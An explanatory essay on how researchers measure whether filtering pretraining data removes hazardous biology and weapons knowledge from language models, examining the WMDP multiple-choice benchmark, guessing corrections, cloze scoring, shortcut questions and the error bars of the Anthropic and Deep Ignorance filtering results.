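# Multiple-choice questions and open-ended tasks as measures of whether data filtering removes hazardous knowledge

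## What a hazard filter should remove and how the result is scored

A large language model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of its training. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text, much of it from the web, and splits it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model predicts each token from the tokens before it. After each batch of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers inside it, to make the right tokens a little more probable. Nobody chooses which facts the model learns from the text, and text from the web includes research on dangerous viruses and guides to breaking into computers.

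A hazard filter removes documents or tokens about a dangerous subject from the training data before training starts. Developers more often train the model afterwards to refuse dangerous requests, but users keep finding prompts that get past the refusals. A model that never learned the material should have nothing to reveal, whatever the prompt. This matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can download and retrain. Some of what developers call safety filtering has other targets. The filter in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) removes sexual content and personal data, and the developer leaves the detection of individual harms for later.

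### The filtered model and its unfiltered twin

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, describe a filter for dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful applications. The first stage searches each document for words on a blocklist, which a language model compiled from 24,453 documents on the subject. Nearly 92% of the pretraining documents contain fewer than two listed words and pass. The rest go to a classifier, a small model that estimates whether the text is about dual-use biology. A stricter version skips the classifier and removes every document flagged by the blocklist, 8.42% of the pretraining set. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a classifier to find text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, while Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities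 with token-level data filtering*, removed single tokens as well as whole documents.

To measure a filter's effect, researchers compare the filtered model with an unfiltered one that has the same architecture, settings and amount of training, but whose training data still contains the flagged text. Without this comparison, a low score on biology questions could come from the missing documents, but also from a small model, a short training run or a general weakness at exam questions. Filtering leaves less text to train on, so O'Brien and colleagues trained their filtered models on some of it twice, which brought every model to a total of 550 billion tokens. Because only the data differs, a gap between the two scores is an effect of the filter. EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance* article, a shorter account by the research group that led the project, gives this reason for the design.

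The twin requires a second pretraining run, and the compute this takes limits what a study can measure. O'Brien and colleagues trained their models only until the unfiltered one could answer half of the biology questions, and used the rest of their compute to test variations of the filter. Guessing among four options already scores 25%, so the largest fall they could have observed was about 25 points.

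A filter should also leave the model's other knowledge and abilities intact. A developer could get a perfect score for removing hazardous knowledge by ruining the model, so nearly every experiment also reports a second score, most often accuracy on MMLU, a general multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects.

### The usual yardstick

The hazard score nearly always comes from one test, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. They published it because governments and AI companies were testing models for dangerous capabilities in private, so outsiders could not use those tests to check whether a remedy worked. The private tests also covered only a few narrow routes to misuse. The first release of WMDP held 4,157 questions, according to the Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* announcement. The current version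 holds 3,668, of which 1,273 concern biology, 1,987 cybersecurity and 408 chemistry. Each question has four options and one right answer.

A public test that asked directly about weapons would reveal dangerous information in its answer key. Li and colleagues therefore wrote the WMDP questions about knowledge near the hazard, including precursors of dangerous information, closely related information, and single components that do little harm on their own. Experts removed any question they judged sensitive. Two further experts checked each biology and chemistry question, and lawyers compared the whole set with American export rules. A high WMDP score therefore shows that a model knows material close to the hazard, but that it knows the hazardous material itself is an inference.

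Li and colleagues tested that inference once, using 122 biology questions they had withheld from publication as too sensitive. They put these questions to Zephyr-7B, a small open model, before and after unlearning, which alters a finished model's weights so that it loses a subject. (WMDP was built partly to measure unlearning.) Both times, accuracy on the withheld questions was close to accuracy on the public ones. This is decent evidence that the public questions stand in for more dangerous ones, but it comes from one model and one method. The withheld questions also had the same four-option format, so the test doesn't show whether the ability to choose an answer indicates any other ability.

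The authors warned that four-option questions may miss hazards that appear only when a model carries out a larger task from start to finish. A model that has memorised a sentence may also score as well as one that understands it. They thought this was especially likely in biology, where many questions came from open-access papers that models had probably read in training. A right answer also doesn't show that the model would give a malicious user timely, useful help. They wrote that relying on WMDP alone could create "a false sense of model safety after unlearning", and suggested open-ended conversation tests as a possible improvement.

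Li and colleagues also released a collection of biology papers for researchers to use in removing knowledge from models, and it includes the papers from which they wrote the WMDP questions. O'Brien and colleagues drew their blocklist from that collection. This was sensible, since the collection is a ready-made sample of what they wanted to remove, but it means the filter targets the sources of the test. A fall in the score is therefore good evidence that the filter removed the knowledge WMDP tests, and somewhat weaker evidence that it removed dangerous biology the collection leaves out.

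WMDP is still the usual yardstick at the end of 2026, despite such limits being on record since 2024, partly because it is cheap and public. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, find its questions textbook-like and often close to a science quiz, but point out that benchmarks of this sort are the only evaluations that allow easy numerical comparison between companies and over time. WMDP also comes with documents to filter or forget, which is one reason EleutherAI chose it. *ICCU*, a paper on unlearning from May 2026, notes that ordinary models already have the knowledge, so a researcher can start from an off-the-shelf model without first teaching it anything.

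Researchers also keep using WMDP out of habit, and because anyone who switched to a better test would have no earlier results to compare with. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, another unlearning paper from 2026, reports its WMDP result on Zephyr-7B, a 2023 model, so that the baseline figures can come directly from Li and colleagues. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) also uses Zephyr-7B, and *Hallucination-Guided Unlearning* (2026) calls WMDP the standard benchmark.

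Developers of the largest models also report WMDP scores. In Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), four leading models score between 88% and just over 90% on the biology part, compared with about 60% for experts who answered a subset. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* lists WMDP alongside a test of practical virology. When scores are this high, they hardly distinguish one strong model from another. Filtering experiments involve lower scores, because the model should be losing points, and the problem at that end of the scale is chance level.

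### From choosing an answer to doing the work

Multiple choice is the least demanding of several ways to test what a model has lost. As a harmless example, suppose a developer filters the training data to keep a model ignorant of bread-making. A tester asks why many bakers let flour and water rest together before adding the salt. The answer is that salt tightens the gluten, the stretchy protein network in dough, and slows the flour's absorption of water.

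In the multiple-choice version, the tester adds three wrong options: salt evaporates from wet dough, salt turns starch into sugar, and salt makes flour float. In Li and colleagues' procedure, software reads the probability the model assigns to each of the letters A, B, C and D as the next token, and counts the most probable letter as the answer. The model writes nothing and only has to give the right option a higher probability than the other three. It can do part of this without knowing about baking, since general chemistry knowledge is enough to rule out evaporating salt. O'Brien and colleagues found that WMDP's biology questions also have shortcuts.

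Cloze scoring takes the comparison away. The software shows the model the question followed by a single answer, records how probable the model finds those words, and repeats this for the other three. Long answers are less probable merely because they contain more words, so the score is an average over the answer's tokens:

score = (1/L) × [log p(w₁ | question) + log p(w₂ | question, w₁) + … + log p(w_L | question, w₁ … w_(L−1))]

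Here L is the number of tokens in the answer, w₁ to w_L are the tokens, and p is the probability the model gives each one. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice, so chance level is still roughly 25%. But the sentence about gluten must now get a high probability on its own, without three less plausible sentences next to it. O'Brien and colleagues had to drop questions that make sense only with all the options in view, such as those with "all of the above", and kept 1,076 of the 1,273. With this method, a true answer in stiff wording can lose to a false one that reads smoothly.

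In an open-ended task, the tester asks the question without listing possible answers. Nothing in the prompt mentions gluten, so the model has to bring it up. Lucky guesses become rare, which removes the 25% floor. But an expert, another model or a person with a rubric has to grade the answer, and graders make mistakes. The model must also be able to write a usable reply, which is an obstacle in this field because a model fresh from pretraining continues text and has had no practice in answering people. O'Brien and colleagues gave this as one reason for staying with multiple choice.

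A task measure goes further by giving the model a recipe, a record of times and temperatures and a description of a flat, gummy loaf, and asking what to change. The early salt may have caused the problem or may be irrelevant. The model has to combine the relevant facts and propose steps in an order that works, and one bad step can spoil the rest. However, it may succeed with less knowledge than the free-form question required if the record contains enough clues or the tester lets it search the web.

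The last test is a trial with people. For example, forty volunteers who have never baked could each make a loaf, half of them using the model and the internet and the other half using the internet alone. Judges would cut open each loaf without knowing which group it came from. The volunteers would have to ask sensible questions, notice bad advice and knead the dough themselves. The score is the difference between the two groups' results, so a model that contains many correct facts about bread would score nothing if the volunteers could do equally well with the internet alone.

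Real tests do not always fit one of these descriptions. In ProtocolQA, which Meta reports alongside WMDP, a model must fix errors planted in published laboratory protocols. That sounds like an open-ended task, but the model picks the fix from multiple-choice options. A benchmark's name is therefore not enough to establish what a model had to produce.

### Taking the guesses out of a score

Raw accuracy on four-option questions flatters an ignorant model. The simplest correction supposes that a model knows a share k of the answers and picks at random on all the others. It then gets every known question right and a quarter of the unknown ones, so its accuracy a is

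a = k + (1 − k)/4, and therefore k = (a − 0.25)/0.75.

The unfiltered baseline model from O'Brien and colleagues scored 50% on the 1,273 biology questions. For that score, the formula gives k = 0.25/0.75, or one third. A model that knew a third of the answers would get about 424 questions right from knowledge and guess correctly on about 212 of the other 849, for a total of 636, or about half.

The correction changes how large an effect looks. Li and colleagues used unlearning to lower Zephyr-7B's score on the biology questions from 63.7% to 31.2%, a drop of about half. Over the same change, k fell from 52% to 8%, a drop of more than four fifths.

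The test is also imprecise for models that score near chance. A model that guesses on all 1,273 questions will usually score within about 2.4 points of 25%. Dividing by 0.75 gives an uncertainty of roughly three points in k, so the score cannot reliably distinguish a model with knowledge of about 40 answers from one with none. For the 408 chemistry questions, the uncertainty in k is between five and six points. When both models in a comparison score close to chance, this noise can hide a real difference between them, which is called the floor effect.

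The same arithmetic can set a target score. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment*, an April 2026 paper on unlearning and other defences, reports that 20 of 128 WMDP cybersecurity questions checked by hand tested nothing dangerous. A model that lost all the dangerous knowledge and nothing else should still do well on those 20. If it scores at chance (25%) on the other 108 and matches the original model's overall score of 58% on the 20, its expected accuracy is (0.25 × 108 + 0.58 × 20)/128, or about 30%. If it gets all 20 right, the figure is 37%. A removal method that lowers the score to 25% on such a test has probably removed some harmless knowledge too.

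This all assumes that for each question the model either knows the answer or has no idea. Real models are often in between. A model that knows none of the answers but can always rule out two wrong options guesses between the remaining two and scores 50%. A model that knows a third of the answers and nothing about the rest gets the same score, so the formula gives k = 1/3 for both. In a written exam, the first model might get nothing right and the second a third of the questions. A filter that turned the second model into the first would have removed much of the model's knowledge without changing its multiple-choice score.

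### Recall, ability and uplift

People who cite a WMDP score may have any of three quantities in mind. The first is recall, the facts that a model can produce or recognise from its own weights. The second is the ability to use facts to get something done. The third is operational uplift, how much better people do at a real task with the model than with the resources they would otherwise have. Multiple-choice questions measure only the recognition part of recall. Drawing conclusions about the other two quantities from a multiple-choice score requires an argument or another experiment.

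Meta's report shows that models with similar recall can differ widely in ability. On WMDP's cybersecurity questions, its Muse Spark model scored 89.8% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.1%. On Cybench, a set of practical security challenges, Muse Spark solved 65.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 93.0%. Anthropic ran its own model, on 37 of the 40 challenges, so the gap is not exact, but the three missing challenges cannot account for it. Meta treats WMDP as a baseline for what a model has internalised and uses other tests to check whether the model can apply that knowledge.

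That example concerns high scores. Ho and Berg argue that low scores are easier to interpret, because a model that fails such benchmarks probably adds little risk, while success is highly ambiguous. If they are right, this helps in evaluating filters, which are supposed to produce low scores. But a low score indicates little risk only as long as the model works from memory. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 new biology questions from the abstracts of scientific papers and asked each question twice, once without the abstract and once with it in the prompt. Without the abstract, the filtered models scored near chance. EleutherAI reports that with it, they came close to an otherwise identical unfiltered model. The filter had removed the facts but left most of the skill of reading and applying them, which a model with a search tool can use.

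Whether that amounts to uplift is a separate question. O'Brien and colleagues note that if a search tool can find the dangerous text, a person could often have found it without the model, in which case the model adds little. Uplift can be measured only by comparing people who have the model with people who don't, and even that comparison can err in either direction. Ho and Berg expect laboratory trials to overstate uplift when the exercise is too simple or the organisers supply equipment that an attacker would struggle to obtain, and to understate it when volunteers have less time and determination than someone who seriously intends harm.

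## Anthropic's 2025 filter: a small drop close to chance level

Chen and colleagues ran their filtering experiment at Anthropic and published it in August 2025. The filter lowered the model's accuracy on hazardous-knowledge questions from 33.7% to 30.8%, where guessing gives 25%. Their headline figure of 33% is the share of the model's above-chance accuracy that the filter removed. They found no measurable harm to the model's other abilities.

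The researchers trained each filtered model and its unfiltered counterpart from scratch. The classifier scored every document for harmful weapons content, and the researchers removed documents above a threshold from the filtered model's data. They drew the filtered set from a larger initial pool so that both models saw the same number of examples. They tried several thresholds, and the 33% figure comes from one of them.

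Chen and colleagues measured hazardous knowledge by accuracy on WMDP questions, with a few worked examples before each question. In their post, they don't name the WMDP subjects and describe the model size only as "medium". For harmless abilities, they tested MMLU, mathematics, prose and code. They also scored MMLU's chemistry and biology questions separately, because a filter that removed too much would damage those scores first. None of the scores for harmless abilities fell significantly at the chosen threshold, although the mathematics results were noisy and rose at some thresholds and fell at others.

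Anthropic also used WMDP to help choose the filter. The team needed labelled harmful and harmless documents to compare candidate classifiers, but had none, so it created the harmful ones by having a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer WMDP questions. The material that helped select the filter is therefore close to the material used to test it, as with the blocklist that O'Brien and colleagues used.

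### How 2.9 points become 33%

Chen and colleagues measure how far each model rises above guessing and divide one distance by the other:

score = (30.8 − 25) / (33.7 − 25) = 5.8 / 8.7 = 0.67

A score of 1 means the filter changed nothing, and a score of 0 means the filtered model performs at chance. The reported 33% is how far the score falls below 1.

The guessing formula from the previous section gives the same ratio. The estimated share of questions answered without guessing falls from (0.337 − 0.25)/0.75, about 11.6%, in the unfiltered model to (0.308 − 0.25)/0.75, about 7.7%, in the filtered one. The filter removed a third of this share, but the share was small to begin with, so the drop is only about four questions in every hundred.

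Without the correction for guessing, the fall would look like only 8.6% (2.9 divided by 33.7).

The post attaches ±0.4 to each accuracy without defining it, and gives no error for the 33%. Suppose that the two figures are independent standard errors. The drop is then 2.9 points with a standard error of about 0.57, roughly five times its own error, so luck is a poor explanation for it. The error on the ratio follows from the two relative errors:

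0.67 × √[(0.4/5.8)² + (0.4/8.7)²] = 0.67 × 0.083 = 0.055

This calculation, which is not in the post, gives a reduction of 33%, give or take 5.5 points, with a 95% range of about 22% to 44%.

Even that may be optimistic. Sampling error from the choice of questions alone gives an accuracy of 33.7% a standard error of about 0.8 points on all 3,668 WMDP questions, or about 1.15 points on the 1,681 in biology and chemistry. A standard error of 0.4 points would require about 14,000 questions, so the ± probably describes something else, such as the spread over repeated runs or different prompts. Both models answer the same questions, so part of the sampling error cancels in a comparison between them. If none of it cancelled, the 33% would have a standard error of about 11 points on the full test and 16 on the two subjects.

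Training also adds noise. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) tested models with one billion parameters at the last 30 checkpoints of training, which are copies saved along the way. Accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, varied over a range of 1.7 points. Stopping a training run slightly earlier or later could therefore move a score by more than half of Anthropic's drop. Comparing several thresholds offers some protection, because one lucky run would stand out from the runs at nearby thresholds. But if the team used these scores to pick its threshold, it may have picked one that scored well partly by luck.

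Small changes in score are hard to interpret this close to chance. Chen and colleagues tried a two-step filter, in which a large prompted model checked documents after the smaller classifier. The prompted model had done best on the labelled documents, yet the two-step filter slightly raised the WMDP score compared with no filtering. They suggest that this is because real training documents differ from the synthetic labelled ones. That may be right, but with a baseline of 33.7%, a rise of less than half a point in accuracy moves the ratio from 1 to 1.05.

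### Why a score ends up near 25%

An unfiltered baseline model can score close to chance because it never learned the material. A fact about a pathogen may appear only a few times in training, too few for a medium-sized model to learn it. Even a very good filter then has little knowledge to remove. In Anthropic's experiment, a perfect filter could have lowered the score by only 8.7 points. The result may still hold for the model tested, but such a small possible drop makes it a weak guide to a larger model, which would learn more from the same documents, including the ones the filter missed. O'Brien and colleagues dealt with this by training until the unfiltered model could answer half of the questions. The filter's effect can also change with scale. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* reports that filtering became more effective, relative to an unfiltered baseline, as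 training compute grew.

A twin can also know the material and still score near chance because it cannot handle questions with lettered options. A filter could then remove much of that knowledge while barely changing the score, and a developer who looked only at accuracy would conclude that there had been nothing to remove.

The test can also fail to distinguish between filters once the filtered models score at chance. In a hypothetical example, a fact appears in 200 training documents, and a medium-sized model needs about 50 of them to learn it. One filter removes 80% of the documents and leaves 40. A stricter filter removes 99% and leaves two. Neither model learns the fact, and if the other facts on the test behave the same way, both models score about 25%. A developer who then used the less strict filter for a larger model, one that needs only 20 documents, would find that the larger model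 had learned the facts. The test might even rank the filters in the wrong order, because two models guessing on 1,681 questions will differ by more than 1.5 points about a third of the time.

This last problem does not affect Anthropic's headline result, since 30.8% is well above 25%. But the low starting point needs explaining, and the post has no test that would distinguish missing knowledge from trouble with the multiple-choice format. Research on small models gives good reason to consider the format as a possible explanation.

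### Knowing the answer and naming its letter

To answer a multiple-choice question with lettered options, a model has to work out which option is right and then produce that option's letter. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Multiple Choice Question Answering* (2022) calls the ability to connect an option to its letter "symbol binding", and counts a model as having it if the model chooses the same option when the order changes.

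Choosing an option and finding its letter can be observed as two steps inside a model. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained probes on two models with three and eight billion parameters. Probes are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Just after the last option, a probe could already identify the position of the option the model would choose. Probes could identify the letter only later, close to the point where the model answers. When the researchers reassigned the letters without moving the option texts, the early activity still revealed the position but no longer revealed the letter. A model can therefore choose the right option and still give the wrong letter.

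Models learn the second step at a particular stage of training. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) isolated this step with a test that needs no prior knowledge. The prompt states that corn is yellow, asks what colour corn is, and lists four colours with letters. All the models in the study could write the correct colour when there were no options. But Olmo 7B, an open model with seven billion parameters, scored near chance on the lettered version after 80,000 training steps and near 100% after 100,000. A developer testing it at 80,000 steps could have learned almost nothing about its knowledge from lettered questions.

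Cloze scoring also detects knowledge earlier on real exams. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) tracked an earlier version of the same model on MMLU. Lettered accuracy stayed at chance until about 400 billion tokens, long after cloze scoring had begun to give a useful signal. After that, the lettered format became the better measure. Similarly, among 15 finished open models, the weakest eight scored near chance on ARC-Challenge with letters but above chance with cloze scoring.

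Newer work confirms this for small models. TII's *NeurIPS 2025 E2LMC* (2026), a report on a competition to design tests for early training, shows that models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters score around chance on standard tests during their first 200 billion training tokens. The same models' scores rise steadily on a cloze version of MMLU. *FineWeb2* (2025), a project that prepares training text in many languages, also uses cloze scoring instead of answer letters, and selects its tests partly by whether scores differ from random ones.

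The clearest example of hidden knowledge comes from Bunn, Wiegreffe and Bogin (2025), in *Fine-Tune on the Format First*. They tested OLMo-1B, a model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. On ARC-Easy, another set of school science questions, it scored 24.7% with lettered options, no better than guessing. Three worked examples in the prompt didn't help (24.4%). But when the researchers instead compared the probability the model assigned to each answer's text on its own, it scored 46.1%. After brief training on 32,000 lettered examples from two other datasets, it scored 57.9% with letters.

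Some of that last gain may come from learning science rather than the format, since one of the two datasets consists of science questions. After training on only the other dataset, which covers everyday situations, the model scored 35.3% on ARC-Easy. But it also learned the format poorly, scoring 67% on the four-colour copying test, compared with 100% after training on both datasets. The 46.1% score is safer evidence because it required no extra training, and it is already far above the lettered score.

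Anthropic's unfiltered model scored 8.7 points above chance, so it could handle the multiple-choice format at least some of the time, but how often is unknown. If it turned only half of the answers it knew into the right letter, it knew about 23% of all the answers rather than 11.6%.

### Twins that differ in more than knowledge

Trouble with the format matters more if it affects one twin more than the other, and Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) give a reason to doubt that it always affects both equally. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, they took a model with half a billion parameters, reset its final attention layer and output layer to random values, and trained it further on a mix of news text and multiple-choice questions. They did this 80 times, changing only the random starting values. When a tenth of the data came from MMLU's training questions, some runs stayed near 0%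 because the models did not produce valid letters, while the rest reached at least 25%, which is chance level. A model three times the size reached chance or better in every run.

Resetting layers is an artificial stand-in for training from scratch, so the split may be less sharp in ordinary pretraining. Still, two small models trained on the same data can differ by chance in how well they handle the multiple-choice format. A filter could add a systematic difference, for instance by removing pages of biology exam questions along with the dangerous text. The filtered model would have trained on fewer questions answered by letter, so its score would fall even if it had kept all its knowledge.

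A general loss of skill at multiple-choice questions is unlikely to explain the 2.9-point drop, because MMLU, one of the harmless tests, is also multiple-choice, and scores on it did not fall significantly in Anthropic's experiment. This evidence would be stronger if the post gave raw MMLU accuracies and not only ratios, since the score of a model already near chance on MMLU could not fall much there either.

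A more direct remedy is to teach the filtered model and its unfiltered twin the format before testing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, compared 56 models and found that those from after November 2023 beat older ones by about seven points on MMLU for the same training compute. They then trained all the models on the same roughly 100,000 multiple-choice examples, and the gap disappeared. Some older models that had scored at chance gained more than ten points. They recommend giving models this same training before comparing them if their pretraining data differ, as they do in a filtering experiment. To test a hazard filter, the practice questions must contain no hazardous biology, or the training would put back what the filter took out.

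Cloze scoring is the easier remedy because it needs no further training, but it penalises awkward wording and puts stronger models at a disadvantage. Lee, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Models Know Models Best*, tested 22 language models on MMLU and found an average accuracy of 63.6% with letters and 40.1% with cloze scoring. Many MMLU questions need the options in view. Cloze scoring therefore suits small models at an early stage of training better than mature ones. Gu and colleagues recommend running both and keeping the higher score. That is sensible for ranking models, but a filtering experiment should use the same format for the filtered and unfiltered models, so that differences in scoring are not mistaken for effects of the filter. *Measurement Artifacts in Trustworthiness Evaluations of Quantized Small Language Models* (2026) notes that both methods are common, so a reader who sees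 only "accuracy on WMDP" cannot tell which one was used.

Another option is to record the probability a model assigns to the correct answer instead of counting right answers. Heineman and colleagues did this for MMLU in models with a billion parameters. The ratio of the spread in scores between models to the variation between checkpoints of one model rose from 9.8 with accuracy to 35.9 with probability. Chen and colleagues already used a measure of this type for prose and code: perplexity, which is lower when a model assigns a text a higher probability. They could have applied the same kind of measure to the correct WMDP answers.

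It would need one adjustment, because a model trained on less biology will assign lower probability to all biological wording, including the wrong answers. A fall in the probability of correct answers therefore doesn't necessarily mean the model has lost facts. One winning team in the competition that TII describes used a score that largely avoids this problem. The score is the logarithm of the correct answer's probability minus the average logarithm of the wrong answers' probabilities. If a filter lowers the probability of every option by the same factor, the score doesn't change.

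### Whether to report the ratio

There is a good reason to divide the fall in accuracy by the distance above chance, because the ratio puts different tests on one scale. A three-point fall means something different on a yes-or-no test, where chance is 50%, than on a five-option test, where it is 20%. The ratio also lets a reader compare models of different strength. A filter that removed a third of the knowledge from a model that scored 50% on WMDP would lower its accuracy by 8.3 points. Without the ratio, that filter would seem almost three times as effective as Anthropic's.

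The ratio even copes with some trouble over letters. Suppose that a model knows a share k of the answers, turns a share b of those into the right letter, and guesses on everything else. Its accuracy is

a = 0.25 + 0.75 × b × k

If b is the same for both models, it cancels when we divide the filtered model's distance above chance by the unfiltered model's, and the ratio still gives the share of knowledge that survived. Anthropic's unfiltered and filtered models could have known 11.6% and 7.7% of the answers if they always matched a known answer to its letter, or 23.2% and 15.5% if they did so half the time. The reduction is a third in both cases.

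But the same division magnifies noise when the baseline is near chance. Each row below describes a filter that removes one third of the knowledge, with a standard error of 0.4 points on each accuracy.

| Unfiltered accuracy | Filtered accuracy | Drop in points | Standard error of the 33% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70.0% | 55.0% | 15.0 | ±1.1 points |
| 50.0% | 41.7% | 8.3 | ±1.9 points |
| 33.7% | 30.8% | 2.9 | ±5.5 points |
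| 27.0% | 26.3% | 0.7 | ±24 points |

The figure in the last row is useless, although it could still be reported as a 33% reduction. Anthropic's result, in the third row, is usable but rough. The objection is decisive against a ratio printed without its error or the raw accuracies, but it does not justify dropping the ratio. Readers can check the ratio from Chen and colleagues only because they printed both accuracies beside it.

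The ratio also depends on 25% being the right floor. If a model with no hazardous knowledge could score 28% on these questions by ruling out implausible options, the surviving share would be (30.8 − 28)/(33.7 − 28), or 0.49, and the filter would have removed about half of the relevant knowledge rather than a third. For Anthropic's models, this three-point uncertainty about the floor affects the result more than the ±0.4 does, though it would hardly matter for a model that scores 70%.

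## Deep Ignorance: answering biology questions by elimination

Anthropic's unfiltered model scored so close to chance that even a perfect filter could have lowered its score by only a few points. In *Deep Ignorance*, a study led by EleutherAI, O'Brien and colleagues trained an unfiltered model with much more of the biology knowledge that WMDP tests, so their filters had more to remove. They also studied how much of a multiple-choice score reflects knowledge. They released the paper in August 2025 and revised it in February 2026, and the machine-learning conference ICLR published the revised version that year.

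All the models have 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens. The first 500 billion came from web pages. For the last 50 billion, the researchers mixed web pages with scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and a large collection of questions and instructions with good answers. This mixture had more science than the one used for OLMo 2, a similar open model, because the researchers wanted a strong baseline on WMDP. They aimed for 50% on the biology questions, and the unfiltered model reached 52.79%. It knew about 37% of the answers by the guessing formula, compared with 11.6% for Anthropic's model.

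In the first 500 billion tokens, both filters removed every document that contained at least two terms from a blocklist. In the last 50 billion, the strong filter did the same and removed 9.36% of documents, while the weak filter kept flagged documents that a classifier rated harmless and removed 4.96%. The two filtered models' training data therefore differs only in the last eleventh, so there is little reason to expect their scores to differ much.

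### Ways to be right without knowing

O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option gets 46% of the biology questions right. People who write test questions often add qualifications to the right answer so that nobody can dispute it, and take less trouble over the wrong ones. Choosing by length requires no biology, but under the guessing formula, a model that did so would appear to know 28% of the answers. It would also outscore both filtered models, which get about 40% on the full test. The filtered models could therefore have got their scores without knowing any biology, although there is no evidence that they chose by length.

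A model can also rule out implausible options. One WMDP question is about what an enzyme does in influenza viruses. The four options alone show that the subject is a virus with an RNA genome. A model that knows roughly how such viruses multiply can reject the option in which the enzyme works from the host's DNA. The right option is also the longest, so a model that knows nothing about viruses could still find it.

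To see how many questions have this weakness, the researchers showed three large models the options without the question. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B chose the right option 54.67% of the time, Llama 4 Scout 51.38% and OLMo 2 32B 50.12%. Llama 3.3's training data reportedly ends in December 2023, three months before WMDP's release, so that model is unlikely to have memorised the test.

All three models answered 405 of the 1,273 questions correctly. If their successes had been independent, that number would have been about 179 (0.5467 × 0.5138 × 0.5012 × 1,273), so the same questions are evidently easy for different models to guess. O'Brien and colleagues classed these 405 as shortcut questions and removed them, which left 868. The table shows how the filtered models and their unfiltered counterpart scored on each group when given both the question and the options.

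| Questions | Unfiltered | Strong filter | Weak filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,273 | 52.79% | 39.91% | 41.16% |
| 405 shortcut questions | 73.33% | 49.14% | 56.79% |
| 868 remaining questions | 43.20% | 34.68% | 33.87% |

The shortcut questions raise the unfiltered model's overall score by nearly ten points. The strong filter's column has a small error, since its scores on the two groups imply 39.28% overall, not the 39.91% listed. EleutherAI's page for the released models lists 35.37% for the same model on the 868 questions, which brings the implied total closer to 39.91% but still doesn't match it. An error of a few tenths of a point doesn't matter for the large differences in the table, but it does matter for judging which filter is better.

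### What four options can reveal

Research on choice-only accuracy suggests that some right answers on shortcut questions involve more than a trick. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, gave four models only the answer options from three sets of multiple-choice questions. In 11 of the 12 combinations, the models beat the baseline of always giving the most common answer, by as much as 33 points. Memorisation alone did not explain this. The models also seemed to compare the options with one another, and could sometimes work out the missing question.

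Later models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives some idea of how they choose an option without seeing the question. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) read such reasoning from models that had seen only the options. Some of it was shallow, as when one model chose 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. More often the models recalled facts about the options, discarded options that were factually wrong, or guessed the question and then answered it. When a model guessed the question on a school science item, its guess matched the real question 83% of the time if its answer was right and 9% if it was wrong. Written reasoning may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the reasoning in this study passed three checks, including one in which the researchers planted obvious cues and looked for mentions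 of them.

*From Small to Large* (2026) found a similar pattern with medical questions. The strongest models could reconstruct about a quarter of the hidden questions from their four options, and the models that did this best also had the highest ordinary scores. Knowing a subject helps a model guess, so choice-only accuracy partly measures knowledge.

*BenchMarker* (Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses a narrower definition of a shortcut. One example has four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model that sees only the options might choose the can because it is the only drink, or because it infers that the question is about recycling. A question has a shortcut only if models find the right option but guess the wrong question. By that standard, some of the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues removed would probably have stayed in the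 test.

The *Deep Ignorance* scores also indicate that elimination draws on biology, so a model that has read less biology is worse at it. The strong filter lowered accuracy on the 405 shortcut questions from 73.33% to 49.14%, which removed half of the margin above chance. The weak filter removed about a third. A biology filter should not have lowered accuracy if the models had answered these questions with a trick such as choosing the longest option.

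Some of the fall may instead come from facts the filtered models didn't learn. They were given the questions as well as the options, and a question that is easy to guess may also test a fact that many models learn. Separating the two explanations would require testing the filtered models and their unfiltered twin on the options alone, but the paper reports choice-only accuracy only for the three large models. On either explanation, the 405 questions provide information about the filter that a test without them would lose. The strong filter lowered accuracy by 24.2 percentage points on these questions and by 8.5 on the others.

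### How much the filters removed

The share of above-chance accuracy that a filter removes can be worked out for each set of questions, as for Anthropic's filter. For the strong filter on all questions it is

1 − (39.91 − 25) / (52.79 − 25) = 1 − 14.91/27.79 = 46%

and on the 868 questions it is

1 − (34.68 − 25) / (43.20 − 25) = 1 − 9.68/18.20 = 47%.

The second figure is 42% if calculated from the slightly different scores on EleutherAI's model page. For the weak filter, the reduction is 42% on all questions and 51% on the 868. These percentages have a standard error of roughly 6 points on the full test and 10 on the smaller one from the limited number of questions alone, assuming the two models' errors don't cancel. So removing the shortcut questions lowered every model's score but made no clear difference to the estimated effect of either filter. Someone who has only full WMDP scores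 can therefore still reasonably estimate a filter's effect, as long as they compare the filtered model with an otherwise identical unfiltered one. The filtered model's score alone would be much more misleading.

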